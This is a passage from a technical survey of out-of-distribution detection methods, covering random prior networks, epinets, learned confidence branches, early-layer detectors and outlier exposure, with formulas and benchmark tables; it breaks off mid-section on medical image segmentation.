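Random priors first came from an attempt to repair ensembles. If every label in the training data is zero, all the members of an ordinary ensemble may learn to output zero everywhere, and so agree about inputs that none of them has seen. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a fixed random network pₖ to each member fₖ and trained fₖ so that the sum fits the labels:

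fₖ(x) + pₖ(x) ≈ y

Each member trains on a slightly different version of the data. The members' predictions agree where there are labels, but elsewhere their different random parts tend to make the predictions differ. Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior for linear models with Gaussian noise, but they have no such proof for deep networks.

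Burda and colleagues point out that if all the labels are zero, fₖ has to cancel pₖ by imitating it with the sign reversed. The imitation error then measures how much an ensemble would disagree about a function that is zero on all the training data.

In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the imitation error of a predictor with K outputs has the same distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks. The error is halved because the target and the predictor each add randomness from their own initialization.

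The theorem also shows why many outputs help. The estimate's standard deviation, as a fraction of its average, is √(2/K), which is 71% for an ensemble of five networks (K = 4) and 6% for a predictor with 512 outputs (K = 512). Ensembles often have only a few members, which may partly explain why random priors beat deep ensembles in Ciosek and colleagues' tests.

An ensemble's variance is still not quite a Bayesian posterior variance. For an infinitely wide network with one training point x₁ and no noise, the posterior variance is

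V(x) = Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, x₁)² / Θ(x₁, x₁)

Here Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output for another. Zanger and colleagues get exactly this variance by changing the target. They build the new target from the untrained predictor's gradients, excluding those for the last layer, multiplied by random weights.

Zanger and colleagues tested both results on small networks with 10 training points and 5,000 test points. The gap between the imitation error and the ensemble's variance fell sharply as the networks got wider. But the theory assumes that a network's internal features stay fixed during training, and in practical networks they change. They leave open how well the equivalence holds in such networks.

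### The epinet

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the epinet, a small network that attaches to an ordinary one and gives ensemble-like variation at a lower cost. Its inputs are some of the base network's features φ(x) and a list z of random numbers from a normal distribution. The combined output is

f(x, z) = base(x) + learned(φ(x), z) + fixed(φ(x), z)

The fixed part is a random network that is never trained. The training labels don't depend on z, so the learned part has to cancel the variation that the fixed part introduces. On an unfamiliar input, this cancellation may fail, and the output then changes with z. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same design, in which the epinet's training signal can't change the base network's features.

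*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) describes a version of the epinet that computes a table with one row per number in z and one column per class. The epinet multiplies each row by the corresponding number in z and adds up the rows to get the logits. *LoRA-Ensemble* calls the result linear in z, which isn't strictly true because the table also depends on z.

For image classifiers, *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) averages the predictions over 1,000 draws of z. This is feasible because the base network's output doesn't depend on z and the epinet is several orders of magnitude smaller. *E-PINNs* (2025) uses an epinet with networks that incorporate physical equations. If an epinet receives information about the input only through the base network's features, it can't detect differences between inputs that those features don't capture. A posterior network is limited by its encoder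 in the same way.

### When unfamiliar images are easier to imitate

The most serious evidence against the basic method comes from Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection Via Blurring*. They trained predictors on several image collections and found that the imitation error was often lower on OOD images than on in-distribution ones. Their remedy was to add blurred copies of the training images. The AUROC figures are:

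| Trained on | OOD images | Random network distillation | With blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.211 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.941 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.923 | 0.982 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.079 | 0.983 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.184 | 0.969 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | CIFAR-10 | 0.430 | 0.795 |
| Faces (CelebA) | House numbers | 0.410 | 0.999 |
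| Faces (CelebA) | CIFAR-10 | 0.743 | 0.963 |

The CIFAR-10 predictor imitated the target better on the house number than on the CIFAR-10 image in 79% of pairs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector also accepted 99.2% of house numbers. Reversing the score would fix this case but ruin the good result on scenes. Choi and Chung also tried flagging errors unusually far above or below the training average, but the AUROC on house numbers rose only to 0.411.

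Blurring an ordinary CIFAR-10 test image also lowered its error throughout training. House numbers probably have low errors for the same reason, since smooth images have less fine detail on which the two networks can differ. These low errors are consistent with the guarantee of Ciosek and colleagues. In the formula for infinitely wide networks, V(x) can't exceed Θ(x, x), so an input with a small Θ(x, x) gets a low score however unfamiliar it is. In the extreme case of a blank image, both networks return zero if neither has bias terms, so the error is zero even if no training image was blank.

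Choi and Chung's remedy uses two random targets. The predictor h learns to imitate g₀ on the original images and g₁ on the blurred copies:

L = Σ over originals ‖h(x) − g₀(x)‖² + Σ over blurred copies ‖h(x) − g₁(x)‖²

The score is still the distance from g₀. If the predictor responds to an unfamiliar smooth image as it does to the blurred copies, its output moves towards g₁ and the score rises. The blurring method uses singular value decomposition to split each colour channel into a sum of simple patterns, then discards the weakest ones.

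The blurred copies act as training outliers, so the method loses some of its simplicity. Choi and Chung also used OOD validation images to decide how much to blur. When they replaced this choice with a fixed rule and three levels of blur, the AUROC stayed at 0.96 or above for CIFAR-10. For the TinyImageNet predictor tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.969 to 0.831, and a fourth level raised it to 0.939.

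The random network also has to suit the data. Burda and colleagues warn that if the inputs have the wrong scale, the target's outputs may hardly vary and carry little information. They therefore standardised each input dimension and cut off extreme values. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of the method. It depends on initialisation, and its error fades over time as the predictor learns to generalise, which leaves an exploring program without a signal.

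*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) computes the error on embeddings (lists of features extracted from the robot's observations) instead of on raw images. Its predictor has two more layers than its target, which should make the target easier to match on familiar data. Using embeddings may avoid some of the trouble with smooth images, but detection then depends on whether the embeddings preserve what is unusual about an observation.

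## What can an auxiliary network learn by watching a classifier?

A random prior network learns only from the training inputs, not from the classifier. An auxiliary network can also learn from the classifier's features, its mistakes, or parts of an image that the classifier doesn't use. Researchers have trained these networks on very different targets, some of which have little to do with unfamiliar inputs.

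### Reconstructing the input

Hendrycks and Gimpel added a decoder to a classifier and trained the two together on in-distribution data. The decoder rebuilds the input from the classifier's internal features. They then froze both parts and trained a third, the "abnormality module", which uses the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. Its output a(x) lies between 0 and 1. It should be high for clean training examples and low for distorted copies of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel don't spell out the loss, but the usual one for such an output is

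L = −log a(clean example) − log(1 − a(distorted example))

The OOD score is then S(x) = 1 − a(x). The method uses the distorted copies as training outliers, so it doesn't need a dataset of real ones.

In one test, the classifier identified speech sounds in recordings of English (the TIMIT dataset). The module trained on speech mixed with artificial noise, and the test used real background noise and Chinese speech. In another, the classifier read handwritten digits, and the training distortions were blurring, rotation and random noise. The AUROC figures were:

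| In-distribution data | Test inputs | Maximum softmax probability | Abnormality module |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speech | With airport noise | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| English speech | With car noise | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| English speech | With restaurant noise | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface letters | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits | Characters from many alphabets | 0.95 | 1.00 |

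The average over all nine speech tests rose from 0.80 to 0.97. Eight of the nine used English with background noise, which isn't OOD under a class-based definition, since the speech sounds are the same. The improvement was smaller on Chinese speech, which is a better test. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report no comparison with a module that learns from distorted examples without a decoder, so it is unclear how much the reconstruction contributes.

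### Predicting whether the classifier is right

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, added a branch that outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1. The branch receives the same features as the classifier's last layers and trains along with them. The training images aren't labeled with correct confidences, so the branch has to learn them another way, which DeVries and Taylor compare to an exam where students can ask for hints but are penalized for each one. A sensible student asks for hints only on questions they would probably get wrong.

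The hint moves the predicted probabilities p towards the correct answer y, and the network pays a penalty for it:

p′ = c × p + (1 − c) × y

L = −log p′_y − λ log c

Here p′_y is the adjusted probability of the correct class, and λ sets the price of a hint. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of only 0.2, and λ is 0.5:

| Confidence c | Adjusted probability | Classification loss | Penalty | Total |
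|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.15 | 1.23 |

The best confidence is about 0.42. If the correct class already had a probability of 0.9, the total would be 0.11 at c = 1 and 0.40 at c = 0.5, so a hint would not be worth its price. In general, if the correct class has probability p_y, the loss is lowest at

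c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p_y))

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Even when p_y is zero, the best confidence is λ/(1 + λ), which is one third in this example. So c isn't the probability that the answer is right, and its scale depends on λ.

DeVries and Taylor had to add three things to make this work:

- Left alone, c often drifted to 1 for every image. They therefore set a "budget" for the average of −log c, and raise λ when the penalty is over budget and lower it when it is under.
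- The network sometimes took hints instead of learning difficult cases, so they give hints on only half of each batch.
- Large networks can learn to classify every training image correctly, which leaves no mistakes to learn from. The branch then starts giving low confidence to easy images. Heavy cropping, flipping and masking of the training images keeps some of them difficult.

To detect OOD inputs, they use S(x) = −c. They also change each image slightly to raise c, because c rises more for in-distribution images than for OOD ones. In their main experiments, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 or house numbers and tested them on object photographs, scenes and random noise. The learned confidence beat both the maximum softmax probability and ODIN in almost every case, across several network architectures.

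ConfidNet has a more direct target, the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) point out in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that the maximum probability can be high even when the answer is wrong. If a classifier gives "dog" 0.7 and "cat" 0.2 for a photograph of a cat, the maximum probability is 0.7, but the true-class probability is only 0.2. With K classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the answer is right, and one below 1/K guarantees that it is wrong. Between those values the answer can be right or wrong, although Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the two cases in practice.

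Nobody knows the true class of a new image, so ConfidNet learns to predict its probability. It takes features from just before the classifier's last layer, passes them through five layers, and outputs a number ĉ(x) between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error

L = (ĉ(x) − p_y)²

and the natural OOD score is S(x) = −ĉ(x). At first the classifier's encoder, the part that extracts the features, stays frozen. In a second stage, ConfidNet gets its own copy of the encoder and adjusts it, while the original classifier stays the same.

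How much can this add to the softmax? With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when ĉ(x) equals the average target for inputs like x:

ĉ(x) = Σ ηₖ pₖ

where ηₖ is the true probability of class k and pₖ is the classifier's. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, this would be Σ pₖ², which anyone can calculate without a second network. ConfidNet can therefore help only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong. They often are, because deep networks tend to be overconfident, and ConfidNet predicted mistakes better than the maximum probability, Monte Carlo dropout and a nearest-neighbour method on every dataset tested. The advantage was largest for small networks and simple datasets.

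Those experiments concern mistakes on familiar data. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the work, also uses confidence estimates to choose which of a network's own predictions to retrain it on when it moves to a new setting, such as a different set of street scenes. Neither task is OOD detection. ConfidNet's target doesn't exist for an OOD input, because an image of a house number, for example, has no true class when the classifier's classes are all animals and vehicles.

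### Checking whether early features look normal

A classifier's last layers keep the features that distinguish its classes, but those features may not distinguish its training data from other inputs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) therefore places its detector near the start of the network. The auxiliary model is a one-class support vector machine rather than a neural network, and it can be trained without labels or examples of the classifier's mistakes.

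A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Abdelzad and colleagues take the average absolute value in each channel, so that an image becomes a short list q. The support vector machine then draws a boundary around the training lists. In its standard form, it maps each list to a point φ(q) in another space and looks for a small sphere that contains nearly all the points:

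L = R² + (1/(νN)) Σ max(0, ‖φ(qᵢ) − a‖² − R²)

Here a is the centre of the sphere, R is its radius, and N is the number of training examples. The setting ν limits the share of training examples left outside the sphere, and a value of 0.001 limits it to about one in a thousand. The OOD score increases as an input lies further outside the boundary.

These are the AUROC figures for two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from each class's average features, adjusted for how the features vary, and uses a layer close to the output:

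| Classifier | OOD images | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis, late layer | Early-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Objects (TinyImageNet) | 0.877 | 0.952 | 0.738 | 0.983 |
| ResNet | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.903 | 0.980 | 0.735 | 0.991 |
| ResNet | House numbers | 0.930 | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.987 |
| VGG-16 | Objects (TinyImageNet) | 0.876 | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.959 |
| VGG-16 | House numbers | 0.891 | 0.923 | 0.916 | 0.973 |

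The results are strong, and the detectors are trained without outliers, but Abdelzad and colleagues used outliers to choose the layer. They fitted a detector to every layer and kept the one with the lowest error on an OOD dataset. For CIFAR-10 that dataset was TinyImageNet, which is also one of the test sets. This overlap probably matters less than it seems, because the thirteenth layer of the ResNet had the lowest error on each of four OOD datasets. The best layer did change with the classifier and the training data.

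The choice of test images is a bigger concern. The object photographs and scenes had been shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images, and an early layer responds to fine texture, so some of the improvement could come from detecting traces of the shrinking rather than unfamiliar objects. The paper does not include a test on CIFAR-100, which would help to settle this because its images have the same format as CIFAR-10's but show other classes.

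### Learning what the classifier ignored

Zhao and Cao (2022), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, also think that classifiers discard useful information, but they train a second network to recover it. A classifier might recognise dogs by their heads alone and confidently label anything with a similar head a dog. The predictions of a second network that used bodies would match the classifier's for real dogs but differ for the lookalikes.

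The second network receives the image and learns the same labels with ordinary cross-entropy. To push it towards different features, Zhao and Cao adjust its output z using the first network's output d:

c = z − ε(Σd + (z·d)z)

Here Σ is a matrix describing how the first network's outputs vary together, z·d is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ε is a small number, usually 0.001. The formula comes from averaging many possible outputs and giving slightly more weight to those that least resemble d. The score averages the two networks' softmax probabilities and takes the largest:

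S(x) = −maxₖ (softmax(c)ₖ + softmax(d)ₖ) / 2

The adjustment can be slight. With d = (8, 0, 0), z = (6, 3, 0) and the simplest choice of Σ (the identity matrix), c is (5.70, 2.86, 0), and the probability of the first class falls only from 0.950 to 0.942. The second network can also compensate by learning a slightly different z. So the formula encourages the second network to differ from the first, but doesn't force it to use different features.

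There is some evidence that the nudge works. With ε = 0, the method is an ensemble of two networks, and Zhao and Cao report that detection improved as ε increased. Their two networks also did about as well as an ordinary ensemble of five. Heat maps of a photograph of a malamute show that the first network relied on the head and the second on the body. However, the second network alone was only slightly better at detection than the first, and most of the benefit came from combining them.

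With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the two networks had an average AUROC of 0.819 over eight OOD datasets, compared with 0.787 for the baseline, maximum softmax probability, and 0.799 for the best of five other methods that leave the classifier unchanged. With a hundred ImageNet classes, the corresponding averages were 0.769, 0.752 and 0.759. Three of the eight datasets show birds, dogs, and cats and dogs. These animals are all CIFAR-10 classes, so a CIFAR-10 classifier ought to recognise them, which helps explain why every method scored only about 0.56 to 0.73 on those datasets. Without those three, the CIFAR-10 averages are 0.901 for the two networks and 0.876 for the baseline.

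Zhao and Cao also tried different architectures for the second network:

| Second network | Average AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 128 units | 0.800 |
| VGG19 | 0.812 |
| ResNet18 | 0.819 |
| DenseNet100 | 0.827 |

These figures range from 80.0 to 82.7. They don't name the measure, but the ResNet18 entry, 81.9, matches the average AUROC in their main results. The shallow network added little to the baseline's 0.787. They conclude that detection depends on how powerful the second network is. That may be true, but a DenseNet might also detect OOD images better by itself, and they don't report its score alone.

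### Adding a distribution to a finished model

A post-hoc method adds an uncertainty estimate to a model that is already trained. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning Using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, Shen, Bu and colleagues (2023) freeze a classifier and train a small network on features from several of the classifier's layers. The small network learns from the original training labels, with the same loss as a posterior network. It outputs the concentrations of a Dirichlet distribution, so a detector can use any of the scores for Dirichlet networks, such as mutual information or differential entropy.

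The method is convenient when retraining a large classifier is impractical. But a later theorem by Shen, Ryu and colleagues about that loss applies here too, so the spread on familiar inputs reflects a setting rather than a lack of knowledge. Detection depends on how the frozen features, and the small network that takes them as input, happen to respond to an unfamiliar image.

Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, do something similar for models that predict quantities. Their estimator, IO-CUE, receives both the input x and the finished model's prediction f(x), and outputs a variance g. It needs no access to the model's weights or features. The loss is

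L = (y − f(x))² / (2g) + ½ log g

The loss is lowest when the variance g equals the average squared error for similar inputs and predictions. If a model that estimates distances is typically wrong by 0.2 metres, the best variance is 0.04. The variance is also the OOD score.

Bramlage and Curio tested IO-CUE on a model that estimates the distance to each point in photographs of rooms. The OOD images were mirror images of room photographs, and street scenes from a driving dataset. On the mirror images, IO-CUE had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for BayesCap, an earlier post-hoc method, and 0.97 for an ensemble of five models. Both post-hoc methods did slightly better on the street scenes but were still far behind the ensemble.

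Detection improved markedly when Bramlage and Curio added blurred and recoloured copies of the room photographs to the estimator's training data. In another experiment, they added mirror images, and the AUROC on street scenes rose from 0.6 to 0.99 with their largest estimator and from 0.5 to 0.9 with their smallest. None of the added images showed a street, but they gave the estimator examples of the distance model making larger mistakes than it makes on its own training data.

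### Does predicting mistakes help with unfamiliar inputs?

The main argument against many of these methods has two parts. A network that learns to predict mistakes on familiar data has no direct reason to react to unfamiliar data. And if it receives only the classifier's features, it can't recover anything that those features have lost. The methods differ in how exposed they are to each part:

| Auxiliary network | Learns from the classifier's mistakes? | Limited to the classifier's features? |
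|---|---|---|
| Abnormality module | No, from distorted inputs | No, it also uses the reconstruction error |
| Confidence branch | Yes | Yes, but its training also shapes them |
| ConfidNet | Yes | At first, until it adjusts its own encoder |
| Early-layer detector | No, from features alone | Yes, but from an early layer |
| Dual representation learning | No, from labels | No, it also sees the image |
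| Dirichlet meta-model | No, from labels | Yes |
| IO-CUE | Yes | No, it sees the input and the prediction |

Unfamiliar inputs can leave a classifier's error rate almost unchanged. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiment, background noise raised the error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Even a perfect error detector would have separated noisy speech from clean speech with an AUROC of only about 0.504. The abnormality module could do far better because it had learned to recognise distortion, whether or not it caused mistakes.

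For new classes, however, predicting mistakes is nearly the same as detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong about every house number, so if it is also wrong about 8% of CIFAR-10 images, a perfect predictor of its mistakes would separate the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.96. Predicting mistakes is therefore a reasonable goal here, but the training data contain no mistakes on new classes, so the auxiliary network has to extrapolate from how the classifier fails on familiar images.

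DeVries and Taylor's results are the best evidence that it can. They also found that misclassified CIFAR-10 or house-number images can stand in for OOD images when setting the detection threshold, which suggests that the confidence branch responds similarly to both. Pearce and colleagues' account of the softmax offers a possible reason. If unfamiliar images activate a classifier's features weakly or in odd combinations, they may resemble the familiar images it misclassifies.

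A broader comparison is less favourable to learned confidence as an OOD score. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) trained networks with ConfidNet's and DeVries and Taylor's methods and computed 22 scores on each, including the learned confidence. They compared OOD images only with in-distribution images that the classifier got right, so that a score would get no credit for finding ordinary mistakes. On a standard convolutional network, learned confidence was among the best scores for finding mistakes on familiar images. For OOD images that closely resembled the training data, the energy and the largest logit led most consistently. For less similar OOD images, the leading scores were mainly those based on the position of an image's features relative to the classes.

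All of those scores came from the same trained networks, so the features and logits contained information about unfamiliarity that the learned confidence did not reflect. This supports the first part of the argument and weakens the second. In these networks, the training target seems to have been a bigger problem than lost information.

The second part is still logically true, as it is for epinets and posterior networks. Abdelzad and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that it matters in practice. They fitted a one-class support vector machine to each layer in turn, and the best layer was always an early one. But this kind of detector works better in some feature spaces than in others, so its failure on late features doesn't prove that they lack the information.

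Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that removing information can help. When they discarded the directions in which the last-layer features of their convolutional networks varied least, the Mahalanobis detector improved in 50 of 64 comparisons. Those directions apparently held more noise than information about unfamiliar inputs.

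## How much depends on the outliers used in training?

Dirichlet prior networks learn from outliers during training, as do several auxiliary networks, such as the abnormality module, which uses distorted copies. Nobody can collect examples of every input a classifier might receive, so a developer has to choose a few kinds of outlier and hope the training also works for others.

### Where the outliers come from

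The simplest source is another real dataset. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned softmax classifiers with the loss

L = E_in[−log p_y] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ log pₖ]

The second term is lowest when the K probabilities are equal. With ten classes, its minimum is 2.30, and it rises to 4.15 if one class gets a probability of 0.91 and the other nine get 0.01 each. Nandy and colleagues used the same kind of loss for their softmax comparison.

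For CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images that its creators later withdrew because some were offensive. Hendrycks and colleagues first removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. Averaged over several OOD test sets, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from 0.893 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 on CIFAR-100. Outliers also raised the AUROC of DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch from 0.869 to 0.937 on CIFAR-10. In *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues changed the outlier term to Σ |1/K − pₖ| and added a penalty when average confidence on the training data differs from accuracy. They report better detection than with the original loss.

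A second network can also generate the outliers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a classifier together with a generator G, which makes images, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real:

L = E_in[−log p_y] + β E_G[KL(U‖p)] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

Here U gives every class the same probability, and KL(U‖p) equals the outlier term in outlier exposure minus log K. Training adjusts the classifier to lower the first two terms, the discriminator to raise the last two, and the generator to lower the second and fourth. Lowering the second term makes the classifier less sure about the generated images, and lowering the fourth makes the images look more real. Together, these push the generated images towards the edge of the training distribution.

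In Lee and colleagues' tests, training with generated outliers cut the share of scene photographs that a CIFAR-10 classifier accepted (FPR95) from 86% to 61%, but they tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran the same code with one default setting for every test, generated outliers raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896. Fine-tuning that network on real outliers then raised the average to 0.972.

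Most images in a large collection are easy to tell from the training data and teach the detector little. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, therefore select the outliers as training proceeds. Their classifier has an extra "background" class for outliers, whose probability serves as the OOD score. Before each pass through the data, they score 400,000 random outliers, sort them from least to most OOD, skip the first part of the list and train on the next 100,000. They also alter some outliers to make them harder to detect. The table gives the average FPR95 on six unaltered OOD datasets:

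| Trained on | Skip none | Skip 12.5% | Skip 25% | Skip 50% | Skip 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.4% | 26.9% | 32.4% | 32.3% | 38.6% |

The hardest outliers work best for house numbers but not for CIFAR, because Tiny Images contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images. Using those as outliers trains the network to reject images from its own classes.

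Noise is the easiest source of outliers to generate, but usually the least effective. Hendrycks and colleagues tried noisy copies of training images, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before. They limit this finding to complex data. Handwritten digits are simpler, which may be why distorted copies worked for the abnormality module there.

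### What the networks learn from outliers

Suppose a binary network outputs d(x), the probability that x is in-distribution rather than an outlier. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of the training data and the outliers, and let ρ be the weight of the outliers in the loss. At any x, the expected loss is

−p_in(x) log d − ρ p_out(x) log(1 − d)

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives p_in/d = ρ p_out/(1 − d), so the best output is

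r(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + ρ p_out(x))

The value of r depends on ρ, but its ranking of inputs depends only on the ratio p_in/p_out. If the OOD inputs encountered in use come from the same source as the training outliers, no other score can do better than r.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues proved in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that several other methods also estimate r. In a network with a background class, the ideal probability of that class is 1 − r. For an energy detector trained with outliers, the ideal energy is a linear function of r. A model of the density p_in also ranks inputs in the same order as a binary network trained against uniform noise, because p_out is constant for uniform noise.

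Outlier exposure estimates something slightly different. Of the inputs like x, a share r have ordinary labels, with probabilities ηₖ, and the rest have the uniform target. The best output is the average of the two:

pₖ = r ηₖ + (1 − r)/K

The maximum probability therefore mixes r with the classifier's own confidence. With ten classes, an image that is probably familiar (r = 0.9) but ambiguous between two equally likely classes has a maximum probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.46. An image that is probably an outlier (r = 0.4) but clearly resembles one class has the same maximum probability, 0.4 × 1 + 0.06 = 0.46. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies the country of a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so outlier exposure gives every country the same probability, both for a photograph of that side and for a poker chip used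 as an outlier. A binary network can easily tell the coin from the chip.

The argument extends to Dirichlet prior networks. Reverse KL averages the target concentrations, so the ideal output is

αₖ = 1 + β r ηₖ

The precision is then K + βr, so it again ranks inputs exactly as r does. With β = 100, the ambiguous image above gets a precision of 100 and the probable outlier gets 50. In theory, the Dirichlet output separates two cases that outlier exposure confuses, but its precision adds no information about unfamiliarity beyond what the binary network learns from the same outliers.

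Real networks only approximate these ideals, so Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods in the same way and averaged the FPR95 over five combinations of training data and outliers. The average was 60.8% for a plain classifier, 19.5% for outlier exposure, 19.3% for the background class and 18.9% for a binary output sharing the classifier's features. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and OpenImages, a large set of photographs, as the outliers, sharing the features raised the average AUROC to 0.925, from 0.890 for a separate binary network.

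### When the test outliers are different

If the OOD inputs come from a new source q, the best ranking would use p_in/q, but the network has learned p_in/p_out. The two can disagree badly. Suppose in-distribution inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and training outliers come from the same curve centred on 4. With ρ = 1, the ideal output is

r(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(4x − 8))

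r is correctly close to 1 at x = 0 (0.9997) and close to 0 at x = 4 (0.0003). At x = −10 it is even closer to 1 than at 0, which is an error because −10 is far from all the training data. If the outliers instead come from a distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation 10, r is 0.91 at 0 and almost zero at −10. Outliers on all sides of the data prevent the error, which is a reason to prefer varied outliers.

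In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, the variety of training outliers mattered more than their number. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The average AUPR (OOD counted as positive) was 0.785 with ten classes and 0.851 with thirty, and further classes added almost nothing. Training with 50,000 Tiny Images worked nearly as well as training with a much larger sample.

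Lee and colleagues' tests show how one-sided outliers can fail. The figures are FPR95:

| Classifier trained on | Outliers | OOD test images | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 0.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 53.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | House numbers | 86.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Scenes (LSUN) | 86.0% | 89.5% |
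| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | TinyImageNet | 86.4% | 90.1% |

When trained with photographs of objects as outliers, the house-number classifier also learned to reject scenes. The CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with house numbers as outliers, learned to reject them but became slightly worse at detecting other out-of-distribution photographs.

Bitterwolf and colleagues' results allow a broader comparison. These are AUROC figures for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with CIFAR-100 as near OOD and faces as far OOD. The OpenImages networks also trained with stronger image augmentation (random alterations of the training images), so they have their own baseline:

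| Training outliers | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, binary output | Faces, outlier exposure | Faces, binary output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax baseline) | 0.878 | – | 0.794 | – |
| House numbers | 0.883 | 0.552 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Tiny Images | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| None, stronger augmentation (softmax baseline) | 0.896 | – | 0.857 | – |
| OpenImages | 0.900 | 0.683 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

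With well-matched outliers, outlier exposure and the binary network perform equally well. With poorly matched ones, the binary output can fall close to chance, while outlier exposure does about as well as the baseline because its score includes the classifier's confidence. When the quality of the match is unknown, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend multiplying r by the classifier's highest class probability. Using only noise as the training outliers gave even worse results. A binary network trained to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise detected that noise perfectly but averaged 0.459 on seven other OOD sets.

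Selecting hard outliers does not solve the near-OOD problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 classifiers with CIFAR-10 images and measured an AUROC of 0.635 for Chen and colleagues' network, which was trained on selected hard outliers, compared with 0.795 for outlier exposure and 0.753 for a plain classifier. Chen and colleagues' network had a different architecture, which may explain part of the gap.

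For Dirichlet prior networks, the evidence comes mostly from comparing different papers. Malinin and Gales trained a reverse-KL network for CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, while Charpentier and colleagues trained one with random noise. The first network was far better at detecting images of house numbers, but it was also a much more accurate classifier.

Malinin and Gales's CIFAR-100 network detected scenes perfectly but did little better than chance at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues' binary output for CIFAR-100, trained with OpenImages, shows almost the same pattern, with an AUROC of 1.000 on classroom scenes and 0.478 on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure with the same OpenImages outliers reached 0.760 on CIFAR-10. We would expect these results if the prior network's mutual information mainly follows its precision, and the precision mainly follows r.

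### An application in medical imaging

Large, varied outlier collections rarely exist for medical scans. Cho, Park and Choo, in *Training Auxiliary Prototypical Classifiers for Explainable Anomaly Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, therefore made outliers by transforming the training scans. Their main network performs segmentation, which means labelling each pixel with the type of tissue or organ that it shows. An auxiliary classifier takes features from an intermediate layer and compares the features v at each position with a learned prototype μₖ for each class:

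D(v, k) = Σᵢ (vᵢ − μₖᵢ)² / σₖᵢ

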